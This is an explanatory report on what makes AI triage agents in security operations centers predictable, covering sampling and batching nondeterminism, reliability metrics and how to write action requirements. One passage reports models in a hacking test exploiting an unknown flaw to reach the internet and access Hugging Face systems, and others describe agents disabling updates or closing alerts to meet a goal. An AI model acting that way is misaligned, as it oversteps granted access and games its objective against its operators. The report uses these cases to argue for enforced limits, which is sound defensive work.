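# Behavioral predictability as a requirement for AI agents in security operations centers

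## What does it mean for an AI agent in a security operations center to be predictable?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organization's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (MITRE, 2022) describes it as the operational focal point for detecting, analyzing and responding to incidents. Much of the daily work is judging alerts, which are automatic notices that something on the network looks wrong. For a long time people judged them, with some help from fixed scripts. SOCs now also give this work to AI agents, some of which can then disconnect a computer or disable an employee's account.

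An AI agent in a security operations center is predictable if the team that hands decisions over to it can know beforehand what it will do with them. Predictability is easy to confuse with other requirements, such as being right or giving the same answer every time.

### One alert, from rule to response

Suppose an employee's laptop records a login at three in the morning from a country where the company has no office. The laptop sends a copy of the log entry to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which stores and searches the organization's security logs and raises alerts. A detection rule, which is a stored condition such as "successful login from a new country outside working hours", matches the entry and produces an alert. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards body NIST recommends monitoring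 login attempts this way and having software filter the events first, because there are usually too many for people to read.

The match proves little, since the employee may be traveling. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, call this a benign trigger, meaning that the rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity behind it is legitimate. Only a check of local circumstances can show that. Most alerts in a SOC are benign triggers. Tsegai and colleagues drew a sample of 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded logs. The largest group, 433 alerts, came from a rule that matches successful logins to a mail server, and none were related to the attack in the recording.

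Someone has to triage the alert, which means deciding whether to close it or escalate it for further investigation. A first-level analyst checks what else happened on the laptop that night, whether the same address tried other accounts, and perhaps whether the employee has a trip in the calendar. If the activity looks innocent, the analyst closes the alert. Otherwise, the analyst escalates it to a more senior colleague.

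If the login turns out to be an intruder's, the SOC takes a response action, a step that changes a live system, such as disabling the account or cutting the laptop off from the rest of the network. NIST suggests that organizations consider automating some of these steps, including moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. It also recommends that staff can still choose containment by hand, and it expects an incident policy to name the roles authorized to disconnect or shut down equipment.

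A person, a playbook or an AI agent can make the decisions at both triage and response, and mixtures are common. A playbook is a fixed, pre-written sequence of response steps that software runs when stated conditions hold. For example, if a login comes from a new country and the account has administrator rights, the playbook disables the account and opens a ticket. (NIST uses "playbook" for written steps that people carry out.) An agent works out its own steps from the alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on alert handling, distinguishes automation, which runs by itself; augmentation, which enriches the analyst's work but leaves the decision to a human; and collaboration, in which person and system adapt to each other. It concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions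 in security-critical SOC work.

### What an agent does with the alert

An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. A language model only produces text, so developers connect it to software that gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it expects. To make a tool call, the model writes a request in the agreed format, such as the name of a search function with the laptop's name and a two-hour window. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested had four search tools and a host lookup. They could retrieve related alerts by rule, machine and time, follow an address or user name through the security records, count alerts over a period, or look for spikes and rare combinations. Each agent chose what to search for and when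 to stop searching and make a decision.

This freedom makes predictability a harder question for an agent than for a playbook, but operators set limits on that freedom. Every tool in that list can only read data. A tool that disables accounts works by the same mechanism, but an agent without access to it cannot disable an account, whatever text the model produces. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a small demonstration of such a limit, in which a language model closed or escalated synthetic alerts while a separate software layer enforced read-only access and logged each decision. All 12 of the agent's actions complied with the policy. Twelve actions are enough to illustrate the layer, but they provide hardly any evidence about how the model would behave without it.

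An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its tool calls, with their arguments and results, in one run. The AI developer Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Likewise, a security agent may report that it has disabled an employee's account when the company directory still lists the account as active. The trajectory matters even when the outcome is right, because two runs may both close the same login alert when only one of them checked whether the same address had tried other accounts. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, analyzed almost 6,400 trajectories to find patterns of behavior and failure that average pass rates leave out.

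### Silent failures and disruptive ones

If the login was an intruder's and the agent closes the alert, nothing visible happens. As Tsegai and colleagues point out, a closed alert may get no further review, so the attack continues undetected. The SOC's records show the alert as handled. The mistake may come to light weeks later, when the intruder does something more noticeable, or never.

Now suppose the employee really was traveling, and the agent isolates the customer-order server that the laptop had connected to. Someone at the business notices within minutes and calls the SOC. An analyst reverses the action, but the orders lost in the meantime can't be recovered.

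Security chiefs seem to worry more about disruptive mistakes than about missed attacks. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which proposes an agent system for SOCs, lists five concerns that executives raise before authorizing any autonomous agent: the financial cost of false positives, whether actions can be reversed, how to test containment safely before carrying it out, audit compliance, and when a human must step in. The first three are about disruption, and missed attacks are not on the list. This is one research team's account of its conversations, so it is weak evidence, but the bias is understandable because people complain when a mistake disrupts their work.

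The difference also affects what operators learn. If an agent isolates the wrong machines, operators quickly correct their expectations of it. If it closes the wrong alerts, they can misjudge it for months, and only tests on cases with known answers will correct them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice is hard to apply to triage, because reading logs and closing alerts looks low-risk judged by the access the agent needs, but riskier judged by what a wrong closure lets through. The guidance also recommends that agents stop and escalate uncertain cases to a human reviewer, which at least makes errors more likely to be seen.

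### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Determinism means that identical inputs give identical outputs. Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs on the same input give the same decision or trajectory. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. Predictability is the operator's ability to say in advance what the agent will do, what it will never do and when it is likely to fail. Safety concerns how much damage a failure causes and whether that damage stays within bounds. The imaginary agents below have different combinations of these properties.

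| Imaginary agent | Deterministic? | Consistent? | Accurate? | Predictable? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inverted.** A configuration error swaps its two answers, so it closes every attack and escalates everything else. | Yes | Yes | Never right | Yes, after a short test | No, every attack gets through |
| **Erratic.** On any given alert it is right nine times in ten. It can isolate servers. | No | Only partly | 90% | No | No, any server may go down |
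| **Blind spot.** It is right on nine alerts in ten and always wrong on those from one old remote-access gateway. | Yes | Yes | 90% | Yes, once the team has found the gap | Yes, if a person takes that gateway's alerts |
| **Brittle.** It repeats its answer on an identical alert, but a new date format can reverse the answer. | Yes | Yes, on exact reruns | 90% in testing | No | Not on live data |
| **Wandering.** It searches in a different order each time, reaches the same decision, and escalates when evidence is thin. It can only read. | No | In decisions, not in trajectories | 90% | Yes | Mostly, its usual error is an extra escalation |

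The inverted agent shows that predictability is no substitute for being right. An agent that closes every alert is a more plausible example. Tsegai and colleagues note that such a system would create no work for analysts while missing every attack. It would also have been right on 82 percent of their sample, because 1,022 of the 1,247 alerts were benign. No SOC should want this agent, even though it would be deterministic, perfectly consistent and completely predictable, and would seem quite accurate.

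Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents that are each right 60 percent of the time. One always succeeds on the same fixed subset of tasks, so its operators can identify the tasks it fails and either fix the problem or send those cases to a person. The other has a 60 percent chance of success on every task, so there is no failing group to identify. Most teams would much rather have the first agent, but its advantage depends on finding the failing group, and wrongly closed alerts are the hardest failures to notice.

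Determinism means that identical inputs always produce identical outputs, which is useful to an auditor who wants to run an old case again. It helps less with live alerts, which are seldom identical because the time, the machine and the surrounding log entries all change. A deterministic agent can still surprise its operators if small changes like these alter its decision, while an agent that investigates differently on every run can be predictable if it reaches the same decision each time.

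*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts it as reliable behavior when a system recognizes that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a human, so the wandering agent's escalations would be successes. Under the paper's criteria, a reliability claim must also define failure, state the operating conditions it covers, and include evidence. The "90%" in the table doesn't yet meet that standard, because nobody has said which alerts it refers to or whether an unnecessary escalation counts as an error. For agents, the paper suggests specifying the work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting authority as if the agent were an untrusted service account (a login that belongs to a program). The specification helps an operator say what the agent will do, but the operator needs the restriction to say what it will never do.

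### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton make several of these distinctions measurable. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control judge their systems, and divided the reliability of an AI agent into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They exclude accuracy because a very capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be dependable within its range. They treat determinism as the strictest form of consistency, which US aviation rules require of flight-critical software.

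In this definition, consistency covers an agent's decisions, trajectories and use of resources. An agent that answers a request with three tool calls and then makes 47 for an identical request is inconsistent, even if both answers are correct. Trajectory consistency is assessed separately for the types of action an agent takes and for their order.

Robustness describes how an agent behaves when conditions change but the task does not. For example, a search tool might time out, a database might return its fields in a new order, or a user might reword an instruction without changing its meaning (the last case is called prompt robustness). A failed search is particularly dangerous in triage. If the SIEM returns an error and the agent treats it as "no results found", the agent may close the alert on that basis.

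They define safety narrowly, as whether the agent keeps to stated constraints and how bad the consequences are when it does not. Their example compares two file-management agents that are both 80 percent accurate. One sometimes misnames folders, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the harm from an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and is catastrophic the other one percent.

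Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" narrowly, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail. This has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that, for example, about 80 percent of the alerts an agent closes with 80 percent confidence should be benign. Discrimination means that the agent should report lower confidence in its wrong decisions than in its right ones. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence on every alert and is right 70 percent of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its scores don't help a person choose which closures to check.

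An operator needs to forecast what the agent will do as well as how far to trust its confidence scores, and an agent can be predictable in one of these senses without the other. If the inverted agent reports 95 percent confidence on everything, anyone who has watched it for an hour can say what it will do next, even though its confidence scores are almost as inaccurate as they could be. Conversely, an agent with excellent confidence scores might respond to the same compromised laptop by isolating it on one run, disabling the account on another and resetting the password on a third. All three responses may be defensible, but the person who has to warn the help desk cannot know which to expect.

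Rabanser and colleagues did not design their scheme for security work. They measure behavior under natural variation and accidental faults, but not under deliberate attack. A SOC agent reads log entries and emails that attackers may have written, and a good score on all four dimensions would not show how it handles them. They also consider the objection that measuring reliability separately is pointless because sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They grant that an agent with perfect accuracy is trivially consistent. However, two equally accurate but imperfect agents can still differ as much as the erratic agent and the one with the blind spot.

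In their view, how much reliability an agent needs depends on who acts on its output. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The same triage agent can be either, depending on whether an analyst reads its recommendation before the alert closes. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which sees agents as a potentially powerful aid to cyber defenders, asks for approval points before higher-risk actions and for the means to review agents' actions and reverse them where necessary.

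## Why can the same alert be handled differently on different runs?

Suppose a SOC runs its triage agent twice on the alert about the 3 a.m. login, and the agent closes the alert the first time and escalates it the second. The cause may be a random draw inside the model, a rounding error on a busy server, a date in a different format, or a log entry that arrived between the two runs. An operator has to know which it was to fix the agent, which may not need fixing if the cause was a new log entry.

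### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. If "close" has a probability of 80 percent and "escalate" has 20 percent, about one run in five will escalate. An agent usually writes some reasoning before its verdict, so the random draws also affect that reasoning and can steer it toward either verdict.

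A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software divides each score by the temperature T before computing the probabilities, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). The 80/20 split at T = 1 becomes about 94/6 at T = 0.5 and about 67/33 at T = 2. The distribution flattens as T rises, as the University of New Mexico explains in a guide to language models. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead.

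Most providers set the temperature to 1.0 by default, so a SOC that never changes the setting has an agent that samples every token at random. Yagubyan (2026) kept that default in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* to measure agents as companies run them.

Lowering the temperature used to be the obvious remedy, but several providers have removed the option. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 returns an error if a developer sets any temperature other than the default. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), doing so can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Microsoft lists temperature among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models don't support on its cloud service. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warned that values below 1.0 might cause looping or worse performance, and its *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation states that the newer model ignores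 custom values. Ignoring the setting is worse for an operator than rejecting it. An error shows up on the first request, but if the setting is ignored, a SOC could write "temperature 0" in its configuration, show that to an auditor, and never learn that it has no effect.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Even where the setting works, Anthropic warns in its software library's reference pages that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". This is surprising because always taking the highest-scoring token involves no chance. The explanation starts with how computers add numbers.

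Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. If a machine kept only three digits, 1230 + 23.4 would come to 1253.4 and the machine would store 1250. Because of this rounding, the order of the additions can change the result:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Writing out 0.1 + 1e20 exactly takes 22 digits, but the usual format keeps about 16, so the 0.1 is lost and subtracting 1e20 leaves 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Both examples come from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. He also added eight numbers whose true total is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

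A model's scores come from very long sums of this kind. Adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same rounding error, so the scores can vary only if something changes the order. A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of calculations in parallel, but the operations that a model needs to produce a token generally don't depend on which calculation finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab tested the common theory that the GPU adds up the results in whatever order they finish. It multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit.

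The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server processes together. Servers batch several users' requests to save time, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the GPU has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, the GPU splits the work between two of its processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor already has enough to do, so it adds each request's numbers in sequence, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two totals may differ in their last digits. This rarely matters, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher.

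The server is deterministic in that the same set of requests always gives the same outputs. But a SOC controls only its own requests, so the handling of its alert can depend on how many other people are using the service. A private server has the same problem, because a burst of the SOC's own alerts also changes the batch size. *Vosti* (2026) points to further causes in the serving software, which may split a long prompt into parts or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request. It concludes that the whole system has to be deterministic.

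To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

The figure of 80 probably exaggerates the problem for triage. The first difference changed the words but not the fact, since Queens is part of New York City, and a triage decision has only two possible values. However, some models are more exposed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports on a small reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy varied by up to 9 percent, and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens, depending on the number and type of GPUs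 and the batch size. None of this variation came from random draws, because the model always took the highest-scoring token.

### Deterministic inference and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab proposed making the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It rewrote the three operations that involve long sums, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. This approach is slower because the GPU can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. On a smaller model, 1,000 answers of roughly 100 tokens took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

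*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, built on the fix and reduced the slowdown. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the remaining overhead at about 34 percent. The slowdown can be much greater on large models, where Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 percent of a server's output. Their system keeps the fast operations and makes every batch the same size by processing each new prompt alone and padding later batches with dummy entries. In one test, a step normally took 19.4 milliseconds, compared with 88.4 using the fixed-order method and 32.6 using padding. The system also ties the random draws to each request, so an agent can give identical output for the same request even at a temperature above zero.

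A single request for a deterministic answer can slow down the other requests on a server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), total output fell by 56 percent when one of 11 requests needed a deterministic answer. The paper suggests that this may be why engineers mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification. A SOC could run live triage at full speed and switch on the deterministic mode only to re-examine a disputed closure, but the repeatable answer it got might differ from the agent's original one. To reproduce the original decision exactly, the SOC needs to have the mode on when the agent makes it. It also needs to keep the same hardware, software version and number format, because Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to these from their guarantee.

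### How small differences grow over several steps

An agent that makes ten tool calls has ten chances to do something different. If it repeats each step with probability p, given that it has repeated all the earlier ones, then it repeats a whole trajectory of n steps with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.97 and n = 10, this is about 74 percent, so roughly one run in four departs from the original somewhere.

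| Chance of repeating each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to repeat, which is probably wrong. Yagubyan ran six models on office tasks with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request, so any difference between runs had to come from the model. When two runs differed, the first difference came in the first or second step 60 percent of the time. But even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, which left few later steps in which runs could differ, so this is limited evidence that early steps are less likely to repeat.

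An early difference does have more time to grow. Suppose one run on the login alert begins by searching for other alerts on the laptop and finds none. Another begins by searching the login records for the foreign address and finds that it also tried forty other accounts. The model then works from different text in each run, so there's no longer reason to expect the later steps to match. But the 74 percent refers to trajectories, and decisions may well repeat more often, as the wandering agent's do.

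### Sensitivity to wording and field order

Even on a deterministic server, an agent can handle an alert differently when its fields are reordered, although an analyst would see the same alert. The model receives the alert as a sequence of tokens, so putting the source address before the user name instead of after it changes the sequence and can shift all the probabilities that follow.

Rabanser and colleagues would call this a lack of robustness, not a lack of consistency. Yagubyan cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues that found large swings in performance after superficial changes to a prompt's format. That study is too old to show how large the swings are in current models.

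In a SOC, these changes can happen without anyone touching the agent. An update to the log-collection software may rename a field, or two security products may report the same kind of login in different layouts. A team that tests its agent only on exact reruns will not notice the weakness until one of these changes occurs.

Vague instructions also make agents behave differently between runs, even when the wording stays the same. In Yagubyan's tests, agents varied more in the arguments they gave their tools when the request was deliberately open-ended, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". Vagueness had a larger effect than the choice of model, although only four of the 19 tasks were vague. In triage, "investigate this login" leaves the agent to decide how far back to search, whereas "search the previous 24 hours for the same address" specifies the period.

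### When the evidence has changed

An agent's input can change even when its model and instructions stay the same. Many security agents use retrieval, which searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt. *The Road of Adaptive AI for Precision in Cybersecurity* (Garg, 2025) describes using retrieval at the security company Averlon with vulnerability reports, advisories and past triage decisions. If analysts closed three login alerts on Monday because the employees were traveling, those cases may appear in the agent's prompt on Tuesday and make it more likely to close a similar alert.

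New material doesn't always help. Garg notes that a search for one kind of vulnerability in a particular Amazon cloud service may return reports on other services, and warns that extra passages can lower accuracy. He is a practitioner describing his own systems, and he calls his account subjective. An agent can also have less information on a later run, because the connector to the travel calendar may be down or the SOC may have deleted the old logs.

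Sometimes the SOC wants the agent to change its decision because new evidence has appeared. At 3:05, the logs may contain only one successful login. By 4:00, the same account has set up a rule that forwards all its email to an outside address. An agent that closed the alert at 3:05 should now escalate it, because closing it again would be more consistent but would miss the intruder.

A claim that an agent gave the same answer on 95 percent of reruns means little unless the tester states what was held fixed between runs.

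| What the tester freezes | What can still vary | What a different decision suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions, alert, all evidence, random draws and order of arithmetic | Nothing, on the same hardware and software | A fault in the test setup |
| Model, instructions, alert and all evidence | Random draws and batching | Variation in the agent itself |
| The same, but with the alert's fields in a new order | Format, random draws and batching | Brittleness, if decisions change more often than on exact reruns |
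| Model, instructions and alert, with live tools | All of these, plus new logs, new intelligence, memory and failed connectors | Nothing definite until someone compares the evidence |

Freezing the model works only if its provider hasn't replaced it since the first run. To freeze the evidence, the tester needs a copy of the logs as they stood at the time of that run, along with the agent's memory and any threat intelligence it could reach. Saving the search results from the first run isn't enough, because the agent may run a different search the second time, and there will be no saved result for it.

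The tester can run the agent ten times on the 3:05 copy and ten times on the 4:00 copy. If it closes the alert in all ten runs on the earlier copy and escalates it in all ten on the later one, the new evidence changed its decision. If it escalates four times on the earlier copy and six times on the later one, most of the variation comes from the agent itself, and a single run on each could have produced either decision on either copy.

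## What should a predictability requirement specify?

If a triage agent is given the same alert ten times with identical data, and closes it nine times but escalates it once, a tester can't tell from an instruction to "behave predictably" whether the agent passes. A usable requirement specifies which actions the agent may take and on what targets, which actions it must never take, and how much its decisions may vary. It also specifies when the agent must stop or escalate, what it does when a tool fails, how quickly someone can undo its actions, and what it logs.

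### Permitted and forbidden actions

A predictability requirement should specify an action and its target, such as "isolate one employee laptop that appears in the asset inventory," so that a tester can check each of the agent's tool calls against it. A goal such as "contain compromised machines" leaves the agent to decide what containment means and which machines count.

Goals are risky because an agent may reach them in ways nobody considered. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives the example of an agent told to maximize uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. A SOC agent told to shorten the alert queue could simply close alerts.

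In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about a more dramatic case. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of its models. To get the solution, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, reached the internet, and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the incident is weak evidence about SOC agents in ordinary use. But the models were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, by a route that nobody had listed.

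The requirement should call for software outside the model to block forbidden actions, in addition to instructions telling the model not to take them. The joint guidance recommends both explicit "do-not-do" rules and hard constraints, such as deny lists, that the agent cannot override. An instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, but no number of clean test runs can prove that it will never happen. A permission check in separate software blocks the action whatever the model writes. Testers can confirm this by sending the forbidden request directly to the tool and checking that the tool rejects it. The permission check has to run on every request because permissions set at startup may be out of date by the time the agent uses them, for example if a spare laptop has since become a temporary server.

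### Harm and reversibility

How much variation an operator should tolerate depends on how much harm a wrong action could do and whether anyone can undo it. The joint guidance recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, a guide for security chiefs, recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Isolating a laptop seems to fall under both rules, since it changes a live system but is narrow and reversible. The most sensible reading is that a SOC can approve a class of reversible actions in advance and must approve the others one at a time.

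A mistake does damage until someone notices it and undoes it. If the damage is h per hour, noticing takes t₁ hours and undoing takes t₂ hours, the total is about h(t₁ + t₂). For a wrongly isolated laptop, both times are short. For a wrongly closed alert, undoing takes one click but noticing may take weeks, so a SOC that considered only how easy an action is to undo would count closing alerts among its safest actions. Some damage, such as lost orders, remains after the reversal.

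A requirement needs to cap the number of actions an agent takes per hour as well as limit each action, because small actions can add up. Isolating one laptop inconveniences one person, but isolating 400 in ten minutes stops work across the company, and analysts then have to release them all.

An operator can also reasonably tolerate some kinds of variation more than others. If the agent usually isolates a laptop in a given situation but sometimes escalates to an analyst instead, the analyst loses a few minutes and the attacker may gain a few. Variation is less tolerable when the agent usually closes the alert but sometimes isolates the laptop, because an innocent employee then loses a morning's work. For an action whose damage can't be undone, the tolerable rate may be zero. No test can establish a rate of zero, so the agent shouldn't have permission to carry out that action alone.

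### Why identical text is the wrong test

The simplest test of consistency is to run the agent twice and compare what it writes. Suppose three runs on the same alert produce these summaries:

- Isolated LAPTOP-0417 after a suspicious foreign login.
- Cut LAPTOP-0417 off from the network because the 3 a.m. login looks like an intrusion.
- Isolated LAPTOP-0471 after a suspicious foreign login.

The first two summaries share few words but describe the same action. The last one differs from the first by two swapped digits, which means the agent disconnected the wrong computer. A test for identical text would fail all three pairs. A test that scored text similarity would be worse, because it would rate the summary naming the wrong computer as the closest match to the first.

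The tester should compare the agent's tool calls, which already have separate fields for the action, the target and settings such as how long the isolation lasts. Those fields have to match exactly, but the wording of the summary can vary. Because analysts rely on the summary, the tester should also check that its facts agree with the logs.

A requirement can also fix part of the trajectory. For example, an agent may search in any order, but before closing a login alert it must check whether the same address tried other accounts. The tester looks for that check in the log of every closed login alert.

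Requiring identical text would also make the SOC pay for deterministic inference, which helps little with live alerts.

### Stopping, failing and undoing

The common instruction to "escalate when uncertain" is a poor requirement because a tester can't observe uncertainty. The joint guidance recommends such escalation, but it also recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. An operator can satisfy both recommendations by listing conditions that software can detect, such as a missing data source, two sources that disagree about who used the account, a machine on a protected list, or an agent that has reached its hourly cap. The agent may escalate in other cases too, but it must escalate in these. The requirement should also state what happens if nobody responds, which is fairly likely in the middle of the night.

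The requirement should specify what the agent does when a tool fails. If a search fails, the agent must not treat the error as an empty result. If an isolation command times out, the laptop may still be connected, so the agent should check its state before repeating the command or reporting success. The Australian guide for security chiefs suggests asking vendors how a product behaves when its data sources become unavailable, because "Predictable behaviour under degraded conditions supports safe continued operations". A SOC can test this by disconnecting the travel calendar and rerunning old cases. The guide also advises testing how the defense continues when the AI tool itself fails, so the requirement should name the people who take over the queue.

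A time limit for reversing an agent's action should specify when the clock starts, when it stops and who orders the reversal. "Reversible within ten minutes" could mean ten minutes from the mistake, from its discovery or from the analyst's command. The SOC controls only the last of these, and staff can measure it in a drill. If the agent has isolated an employee's laptop, the clock should stop when the employee can work again, which may be some time after the console shows the laptop as released.

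The joint guidance recommends logging which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved, and preventing the agent from writing to its own logs. It also warns that complete agent logs can be huge and repetitive, which is a reason to specify which fields to record. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that buyers ask vendors to demonstrate how they would reconstruct inputs, decisions and outputs after an incident. A SOC could test this by giving a log to an analyst who wasn't on duty and asking what the agent did and on what evidence.

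### A worked requirement for three actions

A domain administrator's account controls the other accounts and computers in a company's Windows directory. An intruder who has it can create new accounts or install software on all of those computers. Disabling it by mistake is also serious, because programs that log in with the account may stop working, and the administrator needed to restart them may be locked out.

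The requirement below covers that account, an employee's laptop and an alert tag (a label such as "foreign login" that helps analysts sort alerts). The numbers are illustrative. Variation means differences between repeated runs on frozen cases, and how many runs a real test needs is a separate statistical question.

| Clause | Tag an alert | Isolate a laptop | Disable a domain administrator's account |
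|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | Add one tag from a fixed list to an open alert | Isolate one employee laptop from the asset inventory | Propose disabling one named account |
| **Never** | Close an alert or remove an analyst's tag | Isolate a server or a machine on the protected list | Disable the account without approval, or propose disabling the emergency account |
| **Tolerated variation** | Same tag in at least 90% of runs, with notes in any wording | Same decision in at least 98% of runs, with escalation as the only alternative; never the wrong laptop | Same proposal in at least 98% of runs, with escalation as the only alternative; never the wrong account |
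| **Stop or escalate** | When no tag fits | When sources conflict, or after five isolations in an hour | Always: the duty manager decides, and the system calls a deputy after five minutes |
| **Tool failure** | Retry once, then leave the alert untagged | Escalate if a search fails; check the laptop's state if the command times out | List the missing evidence in the proposal; after approval, confirm the result in the directory |
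| **Time to reverse** | One minute, by any analyst | Ten minutes from the analyst's command, if the laptop is online | Fifteen minutes, through an emergency account that the agent cannot change |
| **Log** | Tag, time, and versions of the model and instructions | The same, plus evidence, tool calls, results and any reversal | The same, plus the proposal, the approver and the account's final state |

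Tagging an alert is a minor action only if nothing else acts on the tag. If a filter hides every alert tagged "known traveler", an agent that adds the tag effectively closes the alert. The fixed list should therefore exclude any tag that a filter or playbook uses.

Suppose the agent investigates the 3 a.m. login and finds that the same foreign address tried forty other accounts. It tags the alert and isolates the laptop. It then finds that someone has used a domain administrator's account from that laptop, and sends the duty manager a proposal to disable the account. Isolating the laptop has cut off the intruder's connection through it, which gives the manager some time, but an intruder who knows the password could log in from elsewhere. Disabling the account may leave existing sessions open, so ending them is a separate action that needs its own column.

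To test the middle column, the SOC could add an old case in which two laptops have similar names and check that the agent always picks the right one. It could simulate a sixth compromised laptop within an hour and check that the agent escalates. It could also put a server's name in an alert about a laptop, which should lead to a blocked request or an escalation. Each test has a clear pass or fail that doesn't depend on what the agent writes.

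### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The EU AI Act's rules on logging and consistent performance cover only the AI systems it classes as high-risk, which probably excludes most SOC agents. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. *Recital 74* adds that these systems "should perform consistently throughout their lifecycle".

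The EU AI Act's high-risk category closest to a SOC agent covers safety components in critical infrastructure, such as digital networks or water and electricity supply, but Recital 55 excludes components whose only purpose is cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) lists as excluded an AI honeypot (a decoy for attackers) that neutralizes threats in real time. An agent therefore doesn't seem to become high-risk merely because it can act on threats as well as monitor them. The draft also limits the category to organizations that an EU member state has designated as critical entities, so the same agent could fall outside the category at a retailer but need closer examination at a power company.

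Agents that can affect physical equipment are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes a system that monitors electricity networks for intrusions. That system only alerts staff, and it runs separately from the technology that controls the grid. An agent that could disconnect a grid controller would differ in both respects. The definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* kept this part when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this part can cover a system whatever its stated purpose. That reading conflicts with the cybersecurity exclusion, and the draft guidelines don't clearly resolve this.

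If such an agent counted as high-risk, its provider probably couldn't use the Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks, because the draft guidelines deny it to systems that form part of agentic AI. The high-risk list also covers employment, so a SOC whose agent scores employees' behavior to find insider threats should get separate legal advice.

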